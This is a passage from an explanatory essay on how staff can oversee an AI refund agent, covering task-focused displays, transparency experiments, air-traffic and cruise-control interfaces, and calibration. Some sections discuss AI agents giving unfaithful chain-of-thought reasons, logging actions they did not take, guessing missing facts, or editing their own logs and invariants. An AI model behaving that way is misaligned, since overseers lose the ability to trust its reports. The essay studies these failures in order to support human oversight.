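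Dikmen's experiment is the closest of these to a test of modelling the environment instead of the agent, because the help concerned lending, not the AI's workings. It supports the approach on the narrow point that knowing the domain makes people less likely to accept a wrong recommendation. It is weaker evidence about constraints, since the help was expert knowledge about judging loans and not a display of limits. The experiment had 60 people in three conditions, or about 20 in each if Dikmen divided them evenly. The investors also decided each case themselves, whereas a refund agent may have paid a hundred customers before anyone looks.

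### Fencing in the model

An organisation can also change the environment so that the agent has fewer opportunities to make mistakes. For example, a robot arm's work envelope is the space it can reach. Factories often mark this space with stripes on the floor, and people stay out of it while the arm is moving, so the arm doesn't need elaborate sensors to work around them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi extended the idea to other machines, and Scott Robbins later set out five ways of enveloping an AI system.

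Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, used Robbins's scheme to analyse eight AI projects at the Danish Business Authority, a government agency with about 700 staff that registers companies and checks their accounts. While analysing their interviews, the researchers noticed that the agency's methods resembled those in the scheme, although the agency hadn't taken them from Robbins. The table shows what they found and how each method might apply to the refund agent.

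| Method | What it limits | At the Danish agency | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The situations the AI meets | A filter removes images that aren't paper documents | Only messages about an existing order reach it |
| Training data | What the AI learns from | Staff decide when and on what to retrain, and no model goes on learning in use | The model's developer chose the data, so the shop has little say |
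| Input | The sources the AI uses | Staff found a way to rotate poor photographs of identity documents to get more reliable readings | Order records, plus whatever customers write |
| Output | What the AI may produce | Models give probabilities that case workers interpret | Refunds up to the amount remaining |
| Function | The purposes the AI serves | Nobody discussed this, probably because the law already fixed each system's purpose | Refunds, but not accusing customers of fraud |

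The agency had trained a neural network to check whether the founding documents of new companies carried a signature. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, the network classified the toy as a signed document. Its training images were all scans and photographs of black-and-white documents, so its output for anything else was unpredictable. The agency then added the document filter, which rejects images of other things, and nobody had to find out why the network had misclassified the toy.

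The agency's rules also illustrate the difference between enforced and written limits. Its system for annual statements applies around 160 rules. Some, which staff call full-stop rules, prevent a company from filing its report until it corrects the error. Others only warn of an apparent mistake, and the filer may ignore them. One business rule checks whether assets and liabilities match, which is the same kind of invariant as the balance on the lamps.

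For the models that deal with customers, the last boundary is a person, because a case worker always verifies what the AI suggests. This works well for signatures. If a company asks why the agency rejected its document, the case worker can look at the page and reply that nobody signed it. A data scientist at the agency said that this was why it could use a neural network there regardless of explainability. Another of the agency's models estimates the probability that a newly registered company will commit fraud, which nobody can check at a glance. The agency asks its case workers to look more closely at harder cases. They bring domain knowledge, as the better-informed lenders did, but a fraudulent company that the model rates as low-risk may look ordinary to them too.

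Case workers have some control over the models. They can change the threshold at which certain models flag a case, and they can switch off an unhelpful model until the developers have retrained it. One of the agency's team leaders explained that if a company went to court over a decision, the agency would legally need to present only the human's decision. He wanted the AI's contribution to be explainable anyway. In a less scrupulous organisation, the person making the final decision could become a formality that protects the organisation without catching mistakes.

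Envelopes also go out of date. A case worker recalled a time when many bakeries were committing fraud, and said that other departments wanted the machine to find cases exactly like ones they had already seen. By then the fraudsters had moved on to selling flowers or making computers.

Envelopment complements work domain analysis. The analysis finds the constraints that already exist and what holds them in place, and envelopment adds constraints or turns written rules into enforced ones. In terms of Simon's ant on the beach, an organisation that envelops an agent makes the beach smaller. It can't fully envelop a language-model agent, because people buy such agents largely for their ability to handle free text. Plausible false statements are harder to filter out than unsuitable physical objects, and a filter that admitted only safe and truthful messages would have to solve much of the problem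 the agent was meant to solve.

The evidence for envelopment comes from interviews, documents and one researcher's notes from inside the agency. Asatiani and colleagues do not report how many errors each boundary caught. They acknowledge that they couldn't study long-term effects and that a private company might behave differently. They also advise organisations to look hard for an accurate, interpretable model before enveloping an opaque one.

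### Describing software by levels

The refund hierarchy was easy to write partly because accountants worked out the invariants of money long ago. Agents also act on many other kinds of software. In the blog post *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy*, the software engineer Lorin tried applying the abstraction hierarchy to Managed Delivery, a system that runs new versions of a company's programs through a series of tests and then puts them into service.

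| Level | Lorin's entries for the deployment system |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Move each new version through the stages its owner has specified |
| Abstract function | Loops that check which versions may advance and whether the right version is running; a listener that stores news of each new build |
| Generalised function | A queue, a database, a system for running workflows |
| Physical function | The particular products that do these jobs |
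| Physical form | The code, its packaged files and the machines and regions where it runs |

The levels match how engineers look for faults. They generally don't think about how the database works until it goes wrong. When a colleague asks how to set up a test, Lorin answers in terms of functions. When an alarm goes off, Lorin first asks whether someone has just changed the code, which concerns the bottom of the hierarchy.

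The second entry is the weak one, because Lorin's loops and listener are processes, not balances or values, and belong one level lower. One of the loops does depend on an invariant, though. It checks whether the running version is the latest to have passed its tests. Except briefly during a change, the two should always match, and an overseer watching an agent that deploys software could use this relation much as the shop uses its balance.

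So software can have an abstract function level, but its invariants, unlike the conservation of mass, hold only because programmers made them hold. A programmer can change what counts as the "latest eligible version" in an afternoon, and so could an agent with permission to edit the code. The analyst therefore has to treat each software invariant as needing protection and check who can alter it.

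Text is harder still to model, because an agent that answers letters, summarises reports or negotiates with suppliers works on material with almost no invariants. An analyst can state the purpose of a summary, list the files, and require every figure in the summary to appear in the report, but has no comparable rule for detecting that the summary left out the one paragraph that mattered. From a description of the environment, an overseer can learn which files the agent may touch and whom it may write to, but very little about whether it did the job well.

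Where the upper levels exist, somebody still has to show them to the overseer. Lorin had yet to see an operator's interface in this field that showed them well. Ready-made monitoring tools have no model of what a particular system is for, so each organisation would have to build the top levels of the display itself. Without them, the shop's staff would see response times and failed requests, which could both look normal while the agent paid out on false claims.

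## Displays that show the task and displays that show the automation

If the shop builds a display that includes the upper levels, its designer still has to choose whether to show staff the refunds, with the balance on each order, or the agent, with its instructions, actions and reasons. Human-factors engineers call both designs "transparent", although the two meanings are nearly opposite.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the US Department of Energy, distinguishes two kinds of transparency. In seeing-through transparency, the user deals with the task as if the automation were not there. Someone steering a robot arm from another room, for example, should feel that they are handling the object directly, and the better the design, the less they notice the machinery in between. In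 seeing-into transparency, the user looks at the automation itself, so the display shows its responsibilities, goals, activities, inner workings and effects. Skraaning and colleagues prefer to call this second kind "apparency", because two teams could agree that a system should be transparent and then build opposite things.

### Where an ecological display fits

An automatic controller can keep the level steady in the water tank from the earlier example by adjusting the inlet valve. Water flows in and out at 7 litres a second. When the tank starts to leak 2 litres a second, the controller raises the inflow to 9. The level doesn't change, which hides the leak, just as the thermostat hid the open window. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) includes this pattern, in which a working automatic system camouflages a fault in a component, in a list of automation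 failures.

The ecological display still reveals the leak, because the line between the two bars leans while the water isn't rising. It is closer to seeing-through transparency because it directs attention to the water, but it doesn't explain why the valve opened.

A designer could fix that by marking the controller's target level and drawing a line from the mark to the valve. The operator would then see the controller's goal, its action and the state of the tank together. So an ecological display can provide both kinds of transparency if the automation's goals and actions are quantities in the work domain. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues tried something similar in 2002 with predictive controllers, which run large sections of refineries and paper mills. Their article, which Johnsen (2011) reprinted in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, describes operators working from tables of numbers spread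 over several pages, and a redesign meant to help them monitor, understand and adjust the controller.

Such a display can show the refund agent's proposal to pay £45 as a bar against the £30 remaining. The agent's reasons for accepting the customer's claim have no place in it because they are not amounts of money.

### A flight control left out of the manual

Boeing chose seeing-through transparency for a function on the 737 MAX that turned out to need the pilots' attention. The company wanted to put larger, more efficient engines on an old airframe, but they didn't fit under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This made pilots more likely to point the nose too steeply upwards during take-off and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Pilots would also have needed expensive retraining to fly an aircraft that handled differently. Boeing therefore added software,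 the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the new aircraft fly like the earlier ones.

MCAS worked while the pilot was flying by hand. If a sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high, the software silently moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. On Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a faulty sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose towards the ground. The pilots' remedy was to trim the stabiliser by hand, but they could not understand the system they were working against. The two crashes killed 346 people (Skraaning and colleagues print 364, apparently a slip).

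There is good evidence that Boeing made MCAS invisible on purpose:

- Early design documents included a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, though not that it was active. Boeing later merged it with the failure light for the speed trim system, which it had come to regard MCAS as part of.
- Emails between developers and the regulator called for removing MCAS from the flight crew's manual and training.
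- Minutes of a meeting warned that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, approved the approach. Skraaning and colleagues allow that designers may have had a more respectable motive, which was to spare pilots another indicator for a system nobody expected them to operate. They say this motive isn't well documented.

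### What the pilots were missing

The pilots could tell that the nose was dropping, but not that an automatic function was causing it, what the function was for, or that it depended on the faulty sensor. A display of the aircraft alone would have helped only partly. If one angle-of-attack sensor read 22 degrees and another read 4, a display that set them side by side would reveal the fault, much as the tank display reveals the leak, because the two readings should agree. But a pilot who had never heard of MCAS would have no reason to connect a faulty sensor with a dropping nose.

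An overseer who sees only the task environment can get stuck in the same way. Suppose a fault in the carrier's system marks delivered parcels as lost, and the refund agent pays every customer who asks about one. Each payment is within the balance on its order. Staff notice that refunds are rising and cancel a few, but the agent issues them again because the carrier's record still lists the parcels as lost. Staff would find the cause sooner if the display showed which record the agent had consulted before each payment. That is seeing-into information, although it comes from a log and doesn't require looking inside the model.

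Not all automation should be visible to its operators. Electronic stability control in cars corrects for lost traction without alerting the driver, and saves thousands of lives a year. Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show drivers how it works, and warn that showing everything will almost certainly overload operators. They speculate that even MCAS might have been safe as an invisible function if it had acted only when several sensors agreed, the sensors had been better maintained, and the cockpit hadn't overloaded the pilots. The shop could also require agreement, for example by letting the agent pay for a lost parcel only if the carrier's record and the delivery photograph are consistent.

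MCAS differs from a learned model in an important way, because Boeing's engineers knew its logic and could have explained it to pilots in a paragraph of the manual. In Burrell's terms, this was opacity through secrecy. Nobody could write an equivalent paragraph for a large trained model. The fault was also easier to trace than many of a model's errors would be. Skraaning points out that the automation worked as designed and became uncontrollable because its input was unreliable. A pilot who knew the rule could reason from the falling nose back to the sensor. A language model may make a mistake even when all its inputs are correct, so an overseer can't assume that an odd refund means a bad record.

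### Tests of the agent transparency model

If invisible automation is dangerous, the obvious remedy is to display information about it. The most thoroughly tested approach is the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The model divides information about an agent into three levels. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and trying to achieve, level 2 covers why, and level 3 covers what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. In one application, soldiers monitored a robotic squad member through a display that showed its resources at level 1, its priorities in following the squad at level 2, and the effect on its future resources at level 3.

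Results up to 2020 were mixed. Skraaning and colleagues found that people sometimes performed better with more levels and sometimes did not. Trust rose clearly in some experiments, but in one it rose only in particular blocks of data. Workload mostly stayed the same. One experiment supported several of the model's predictions about situation awareness, and another found no effect. Skraaning and colleagues call the positive effects on awareness small but give their size as η² = 0.6 to 0.7. η² is the share of the variation in scores that the display accounts for, so those values would be very large, and a zero is probably missing after the decimal point.

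One problem is that designers interpreted the model differently. They put the same information at different levels in different displays, so the experiments did not all test the same thing. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted a baseline condition. They concluded that it was premature to treat the model as validated.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Better evidence comes from three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. They worked with licensed operating crews in simulators that reproduce a whole nuclear plant. The first two experiments covered automation that runs individual components. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, explain the five types:

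- Interlocks block actions that would be dangerous in the current situation.
- Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep values within operating limits.
- Protections keep values within safety limits.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

According to van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, the new displays showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, with separate displays for following controllers and programs in detail. In both experiments, crews reported less workload, responded faster to upsets, detected more deviations and achieved more of their goals. Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where spoken messages named the failed equipment and gave the reason for the failure. The paper reports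 the direction of these effects but not their size.

The third experiment tested an agent that took over the procedure for bringing the plant from a cold start to half power. Jamieson appears to have described this experiment in a 2011 talk, printed in the same collection as the refinery article. One display showed the planned steps and the current one, and another showed progress through the procedure as sectors of a circle. If something went wrong, the agent paused until the operator dealt with the problem and pressed "Continue".

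This time the displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or goal achievement. Crews detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked the system's information less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. According to Jamieson's slides, the displays increased trust in the automation and operators liked them, but they found the agent's strategy unclear when it paused and wanted more control over the agent. Operators' trust and liking were therefore poor indicators of whether the displays helped crews notice deviations.

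Skraaning and Jamieson urge caution about assuming that the benefits extend to agents. The cause remains uncertain, because the third experiment changed both the type of automation and where its information appeared. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides on the 2009 simulator experiment show that it also varied staffing, overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios. Putting the agent's activity on the same picture as the plant, as with the mark on the tank, might solve the problem if separate displays caused it, but not if crews can't follow an agent and a plant together on any display.

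The experiment may also have left little for the displays to improve. When Jamieson and Skraaning looked in its data for moments when operators had lost track of the process, they found 17 probable cases and had specialists examine them. They concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

### Later evidence, mostly from students

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, including those in the nuclear simulator, and grouped them by what people had to do. In the six where people judged an agent's proposals, making the agent more transparent tended to help them accept good proposals and reject bad ones, without adding workload. In the five where people supervised an agent and could take over, the results were moderately positive. In the six where people only watched, the benefits were unclear, and most of these experiments didn't measure performance at all. We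 therefore know more about how transparency affects an engineer who approves each repair schedule than about how it affects someone who only watches an agent's activity. Only four of the experiments used people with relevant expertise, and in two of those the participants were ordinary drivers.

The newer experiments mostly study how people judge automation's proposals. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission with advice from a program that was right 75 per cent of the time. The low-transparency display showed how the program weighed the vehicles' capabilities, and the high-transparency display also showed how it calculated its recommendation. Participants used the advice more accurately with the high-transparency display.

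Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found the same in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), and also found that letting people choose how much to see worked no better than giving everyone a fixed amount. They planned their first experiment, in which 73 students made 150 choices each, around an effect of *d* = 0.43 from their earlier studies, where the fuller display had improved accuracy by a little under half a standard deviation. That is a useful gain, but students making routine choices work under very different conditions from pilots. In *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues (2025) note that workload rises suddenly when something unexpected happens and the operator can't understand what the automation is doing.

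Other findings should worry designers. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that more transparency made people faster and less inclined to check the automation, but no more accurate. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the extra information from the recommendation. The information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although participants seemed to examine the information more closely without one. The researchers had expected it to help most when there was no recommendation.

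In the vehicle task, the adviser follows rules that researchers wrote, so its display can show the actual calculation. If people check less when they see reasons, they are at greater risk when those reasons are false.

### Whether a model can give its own reasons

Skraaning and colleagues propose a third category, the "translucent box", between the glass box that users can see into and the black box that they can't, but they found no existing method for designing a translucent box. It would give operators of opaque automation a simplified rationale for its actions. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out in ordinary words before it answers, may not describe what produced the answer, even though it seems to be an easy way to provide such a rationale.

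Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful: it can include something that played no part in the answer, or leave out something that did.

Omissions are easier to test for. The shop could give its agent the same claim twice, adding a note the second time that the customer spends a lot. If the agent refuses the first claim and pays the second, the note probably made the difference, and staff can check whether the agent's reasoning mentions it. Researchers do this with hints planted in exam questions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. The rate may be different for a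 current model deciding claims about lamps, but it is far too low for staff to assume that the agent's reasons are complete.

Faithfulness also depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), which cites findings that reasoning models are more faithful than others. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, since a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors. It also cites research suggesting that the reasoning a model writes for itself may be more faithful than the text it shows to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap between the reasoning and the answer. So if a shop has access to both, its display should include the working text as well as the polished explanation in the agent's email.

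Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in a 2025 post that chain of thought may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful". If an agent writes "the customer sounds angry, so I will pay", staff have a reason to stop the payment, whatever else influenced the agent. A sensible justification is much less useful to them, because the agent might have written the same thing if the real cause had been the note about spending.

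Another approach is to check the text against the model's internals. In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues introduced VERITAS in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. It uses a Jacobian method, like the lens that Gurnee and colleagues applied to Claude, to describe in words what each layer is computing as the model writes. They trained a classifier on the results to detect where the stated reasoning becomes unfaithful, and report that the method carries over to other datasets and model architectures. A display could use this to mark doubtful passages. But a warning that a reason is false doesn't give the overseer the true one, and an organisation that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations.

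Much of what a seeing-into display shows can be true without any of this. The table sorts the contents of such a display for the refund agent by the levels of the agent transparency model.

| Level | What the display shows | Where the content comes from | How far staff can rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's instructions, permissions and latest actions | The shop's files and a log kept by its software | Well, if the agent can't edit the log |
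| 2 | Its reasons for paying | Text that the agent writes | As a lead to follow up |
| 3 | The total refunded if the payment goes through | A calculation from the order records | As far as the records are correct |

The level 1 entries can also expose some false explanations. Suppose the agent writes that it paid £20 because the photograph showed a broken shade, but the log shows that it never opened the photograph. Staff can reject the explanation without knowing anything about the model. If the agent did open the photograph, the explanation may still be false, and someone has to look at the photograph.

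## Ecological displays of model behaviour and uncertainty

Staff who can't trust the refund agent's reasons can still judge its actions if they can see what each action would do to the shop. An ecological display plots the AI's actions in the units of the work domain, such as pounds, metres or degrees of heading, and draws the domain's limits on the same plot. If the designer knows where the AI's competence ends, the plot includes that limit too. The overseer can then judge an action by comparing a point with a line, without having to interpret the AI.

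The idea draws heavily on the work of the American psychologist James Gibson, who studied how people steer. He described a driver's "field of safe travel", the area ahead that the car can enter without hitting anything. A driver on a clear road can see this field, but a pilot in cloud needs instruments to show it. In *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) describe their displays for pilots and air traffic controllers as ways of drawing such fields artificially.

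Van Paassen and colleagues found that the designer first has to choose how far ahead the display should look. One of their displays helps a pilot who is about to fly into a mountain, and allows for the seconds an aircraft needs to pull its nose up. Another helps a pilot plan a flight to arrive at a set time, and leaves those seconds out because they make no difference over hours. Staff at the shop would need both short-term and long-term views. The £30 still refundable on an order matters to the payment in front of them, but a slow rise in unjustified payments for broken lamps would show up only over weeks. Van Paassen and colleagues say that nobody has yet designed an integrated display for several time spans in vehicle control.

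### A braking limit on the dashboard

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set gap behind the one in front by controlling the throttle and, within limits, the brakes. Owners often don't know the system's limits. In a study published by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, only two participants knew that their own car's system did not detect stopped vehicles.

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tried to put those limits in front of the driver. Their display was a yellow shape on a 7-inch dashboard screen, and three quantities controlled it:

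- **Time headway**, the distance to the car in front divided by the driver's own speed, set the shape's height on the screen. The shape sank as the gap closed.
- **Time to collision**, the distance divided by the closing speed, set how tall the shape was. It grew as a collision came nearer.
- **Closing speed** set its width.

The shape was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver was catching up with the other car or matching its speed. It became a trapezoid when the other car pulled away. Dashed lines marked the point at which the system would reach its maximum braking of 0.28 g. Once the shape crossed them, the driver had to brake.

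An example shows why the display needs all three quantities. A car is travelling at 30 metres a second, 45 metres behind one that has slowed to 10. The time headway is 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5 seconds, which is exactly the gap the system in the experiment tried to keep, so headway alone looks normal. But the closing speed is 20 metres a second, and the time to collision is only 2.25 seconds. Braking at 0.28 g, about 2.75 metres per second squared, the system would need

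20² ÷ (2 × 2.75) ≈ 73 metres

to match the other car's speed, and it has 45. On the screen, the triangle would be far outside the lines.

Seppelt and Lee tested the display on 24 drivers in a simulator. Each driver made four 20-minute trips, two by hand and two with cruise control available. Some trips had heavy traffic, in which the car in front braked harder than the system could match. Others had rain, which weakened the radar signal. In traffic, drivers with the display relied on cruise control more appropriately than drivers without it, and switched it off before they had to. When the system exceeded its braking limit, drivers with the display braked sooner and more consistently, kept a safe distance and had no collisions. The display also helped drivers keep a steadier gap when driving by hand, in both traffic and rain.

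In Seppelt and Lee's summary, the gains for drivers using the cruise control all come from traffic. Rain makes the radar more likely to fail, but there is no threshold at which it always fails, so the display could not mark a fixed limit. Instead, the yellow faded towards grey as the rain got heavier, and the shape froze whenever the radar lost its signal.

Engineers had built the 0.28 g braking limit into the system, so the designers knew exactly where to put the lines. A cap enforced by the shop's payment software could be drawn just as exactly. The refund agent's ability to recognise a broken lampshade in a photograph is more like the radar in the rain. Its failures depend on lighting, camera angle and much else, and nobody wrote down where they begin. Staff could estimate the boundary from past mistakes, but a dashed line would make that estimate look as firm as the braking limit.

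### Safe and unsafe headings

Air traffic control has limits as exact as those of a braking system, and researchers in the MAHALO project displayed them to people working with a learned model. Controllers must keep aircraft apart, usually by at least 5 nautical miles en route. The solution space diagram plots every velocity open to one aircraft, with direction from the centre showing heading and distance from the centre showing speed. Each nearby aircraft rules out a wedge of velocities that would bring the two too close, and any velocity outside all the wedges is safe.

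Suppose two aircraft 40 nautical miles apart are flying straight at each other at 400 knots. If one turns by an angle θ and the other carries on, the direction of their relative motion changes by half as much, and they pass at a distance of

40 × sin(θ ÷ 2) nautical miles.

A turn of 10 degrees gives a separation of 3.5 nautical miles, which is too close, and a turn of 15 degrees gives 5.2, which is enough. So at 400 knots the wedge covers every heading within about 14 degrees of the present one. Slowing down does not help, because the aircraft would still meet, only later. If a computer recommends a 10-degree turn, the controller can see that it falls inside the wedge and reject it without knowing what kind of program produced it.

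MAHALO, an EU research project that finished in 2022, trained machine-learning models to detect conflicts between aircraft and suggest how to resolve them. Its *Project Deliverables* page lists the solution space diagram among the ecological interfaces that Delft University of Technology built into the project's simulator. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU partnership that funded the work, the learning system took measurements from the diagram as input, and the controllers saw the diagram on their screens. The controllers and the learning system therefore worked from the same description of the constraints, much as the earlier Delft thesis on automation had proposed.

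The researchers asked whether automation should solve problems the way the person would, or should explain itself, or both. Linköping University, one of the partners, reports that 36 controllers in Italy and Sweden took part in the simulations. The advice came from one of three sources:

- **Personal.** It matched the controller's own preferences, which the team worked out from earlier decisions by conventional data analysis.
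- **Group.** A model learned from the decisions of the controllers as a group.
- **Optimal.** A model learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a score.

The display also varied. Controllers saw the advice as a plain line showing the new course, on the solution space diagram, or on the diagram with a written explanation.

The result was less encouraging than the driving simulator's. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's report on the EU's research portal, reports that the display had no strong effect on how controllers responded to the advice. Controllers often preferred personal advice, but sometimes they preferred the group or optimal versions.

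The researchers then grouped the controllers by the distance they preferred to keep between aircraft. Those whose preferred distance was close to the optimal model's target responded as well or better when they saw more, and they accepted and agreed with the advice more than the others. A controller who likes to keep 10 miles between aircraft might see from the diagram that advice aiming for 6 miles is safe, but still not want to follow it.

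These measures don't show whether the diagram helps controllers catch bad advice. The report discusses poorly working automation only as a thought experiment. If a display shows how a bad algorithm works, the researchers argue, controllers ought to accept less of its advice, so acceptance is the wrong thing to maximise. They also noticed that advice can influence people even when it is sound. Their system always moved one aircraft, and controllers who would have turned both slightly had to compare the suggestion with their own plan on top of their usual work. Perhaps for this reason, controllers were open to the system but reluctant to act on its output without inspecting it first, according to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*.

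MAHALO comes much closer than cruise control to the overseer's problem, because nobody could read the models. Stefano Bonelli, the project's coordinator, told CORDIS that inspecting and certifying each of a neural network's thousands of parameters would be nearly impossible. The models' opacity did not affect the wedges, which depend only on where the aircraft are and how fast they are going. The wedges would be just as accurate if the advice came from a language model. But in the example, left and right turns of 15 degrees are equally safe, and the diagram can't show why the network chose one over the other.

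Ecological displays can still show known limits on an AI system's recommendations when its workings are opaque. However, operators cannot use these limits to detect a bad recommendation that falls within them.

### Ticks on a checklist

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied overseers who had no such geometry. Their three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface to an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. It shows the user a trace, a running record of the agent's plan, actions and reasoning, with screenshots.

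In the first study, people gave the agent everyday tasks and checked the results with the existing trace. Of the completed attempts, 1 of 9 failed at putting a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 at listing a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 at working out what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which recorded three items going into the basket, but the basket held two.

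For the second study, the researchers replaced the long trace with one of three summaries and asked people whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | What it showed | Right verdicts when the agent was wrong | Right verdicts overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps, in order | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | The answer in prose, with phrases linked to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
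| Specification | A checklist of what a correct answer required, and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' comments also suggest that the summaries mattered. Several who accepted wrong answers said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed them little besides that process. Of the summaries, the specification focused most on the task and least on the agent. It was slower to use, partly because people kept returning to the full trace to see how the pieces fit together.

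In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the user to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. They got 37 of 48 judgements right (77 per cent) with the new interface and 35 (73 per cent) with the old.

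The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers and caught 13 with either interface. The new interface's two extra correct judgements came from right answers that people using the old trace had rejected. People who found an error did so faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. However, it also raised their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With so few people, the size of that effect is very uncertain, and the interval around it runs from almost zero to very large.

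The checklist looks like an ecological display, since each requirement is a condition that a correct answer must meet. But the researchers placed the ticks by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick if the trace recorded it as met, even when the trace was wrong. The water tank's display draws on separate instruments, so a false reading conflicts with the others, whereas the agent supplied both the answer and the evidence that it was right. One participant said the check mark made the system seem "100% confident".

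Nobody in the study knew how the underlying models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and later GPT-5, reached their answers, so the lack of improvement is probably better evidence about overseeing opaque agents than the success with cruise control is. A better checklist might still help. Software could count the items in the basket itself and tick "one pizza, nothing else" only if the count agreed. Where no independent source exists, as with the aquarium price the agent couldn't find, the box should stay empty.

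The list of assumptions seems the most promising part of the design. It recorded where the agent had made choices its instructions didn't cover, such as assuming that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay less. These choices roughly mark the limit of the agent's mandate, and identifying that limit doesn't require knowing why the model chose as it did. Participants praised the list, and in the second study two of them used it to find errors. Some became suspicious when it was short. Somebody still has to compile the list, though, and an agent won't report an assumption it hasn't noticed making.

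### What 90 per cent means in pounds

When designers have no limit to draw, they often show the model's confidence instead. A bare score is a poor substitute because it describes only the model, so shop staff can't tell from it what a mistake would lead to or which fact is in doubt. If the score is wrong, nothing else on the screen will reveal the error.

How much a score is worth depends on the model's calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose the refund agent was 90 per cent confident in each of 100 proposed refunds, and an audit finds that 74 of them were justified. A hotel now wants £2,000 back for an order of lamps. The amount is above £100, so the payment waits for a member of staff, who sees "90 per cent". If an unjustified refund loses the shop the whole sum, the expected loss implied by the agent's own figure is

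(1 − 0.90) × £2,000 = £200.

The expected loss implied by its record is

(1 − 0.74) × £2,000 = £520.

The gap affects which refunds are worth checking. If a thorough check costs £15 of a clerk's time and always reveals the truth, it pays for itself when the chance of an error multiplied by the refund amount is more than £15. That means checking refunds above £150 at an error rate of 10 per cent, and above about £58 at 26 per cent. Staff who believed the agent's figure of 10 per cent would skip worthwhile checks on refunds between those two amounts.

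The 74 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 100 cases. A standard calculation puts the true rate between about 65 and 83 per cent, so the expected loss on the hotel's claim is between roughly £350 and £690, which is well above £200 even at the low end.

An average can also hide an agent's weakness in one part of the work. Suppose 60 of the audited refunds were for faulty goods and 40 were for breakages in transit, and the agent was right on 54 of the first group and 20 of the second, or 74 in all. Its confidence was accurate for faulty goods, where it was right 90 per cent of the time, but it was right on only half of the breakages. The expected loss on the hotel's lamps is therefore £200 after all if they had an electrical fault, but £1,000 if they arrived smashed.

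A designer could put all this on one picture, a relative of the Risk Mapper scatterplot for the occupation classifier. The horizontal axis would be the amount of a proposed refund, and the vertical axis would be the audited error rate for claims of that kind. A curve would join the points where the expected loss equals the cost of a check:

error rate × amount = £15.

Each proposal is a point, and staff check those above the curve. The hotel's claim for smashed lamps would be far above it. The display shows the model's competence in the shop's own terms, and staff can use it without understanding probabilities. But the error rate, unlike the balance on an order, isn't an invariant. It describes the agent's past performance, so it needs fresh audits, especially after the developer updates the model or customers learn which claims get paid.

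### How well calibrated language models are

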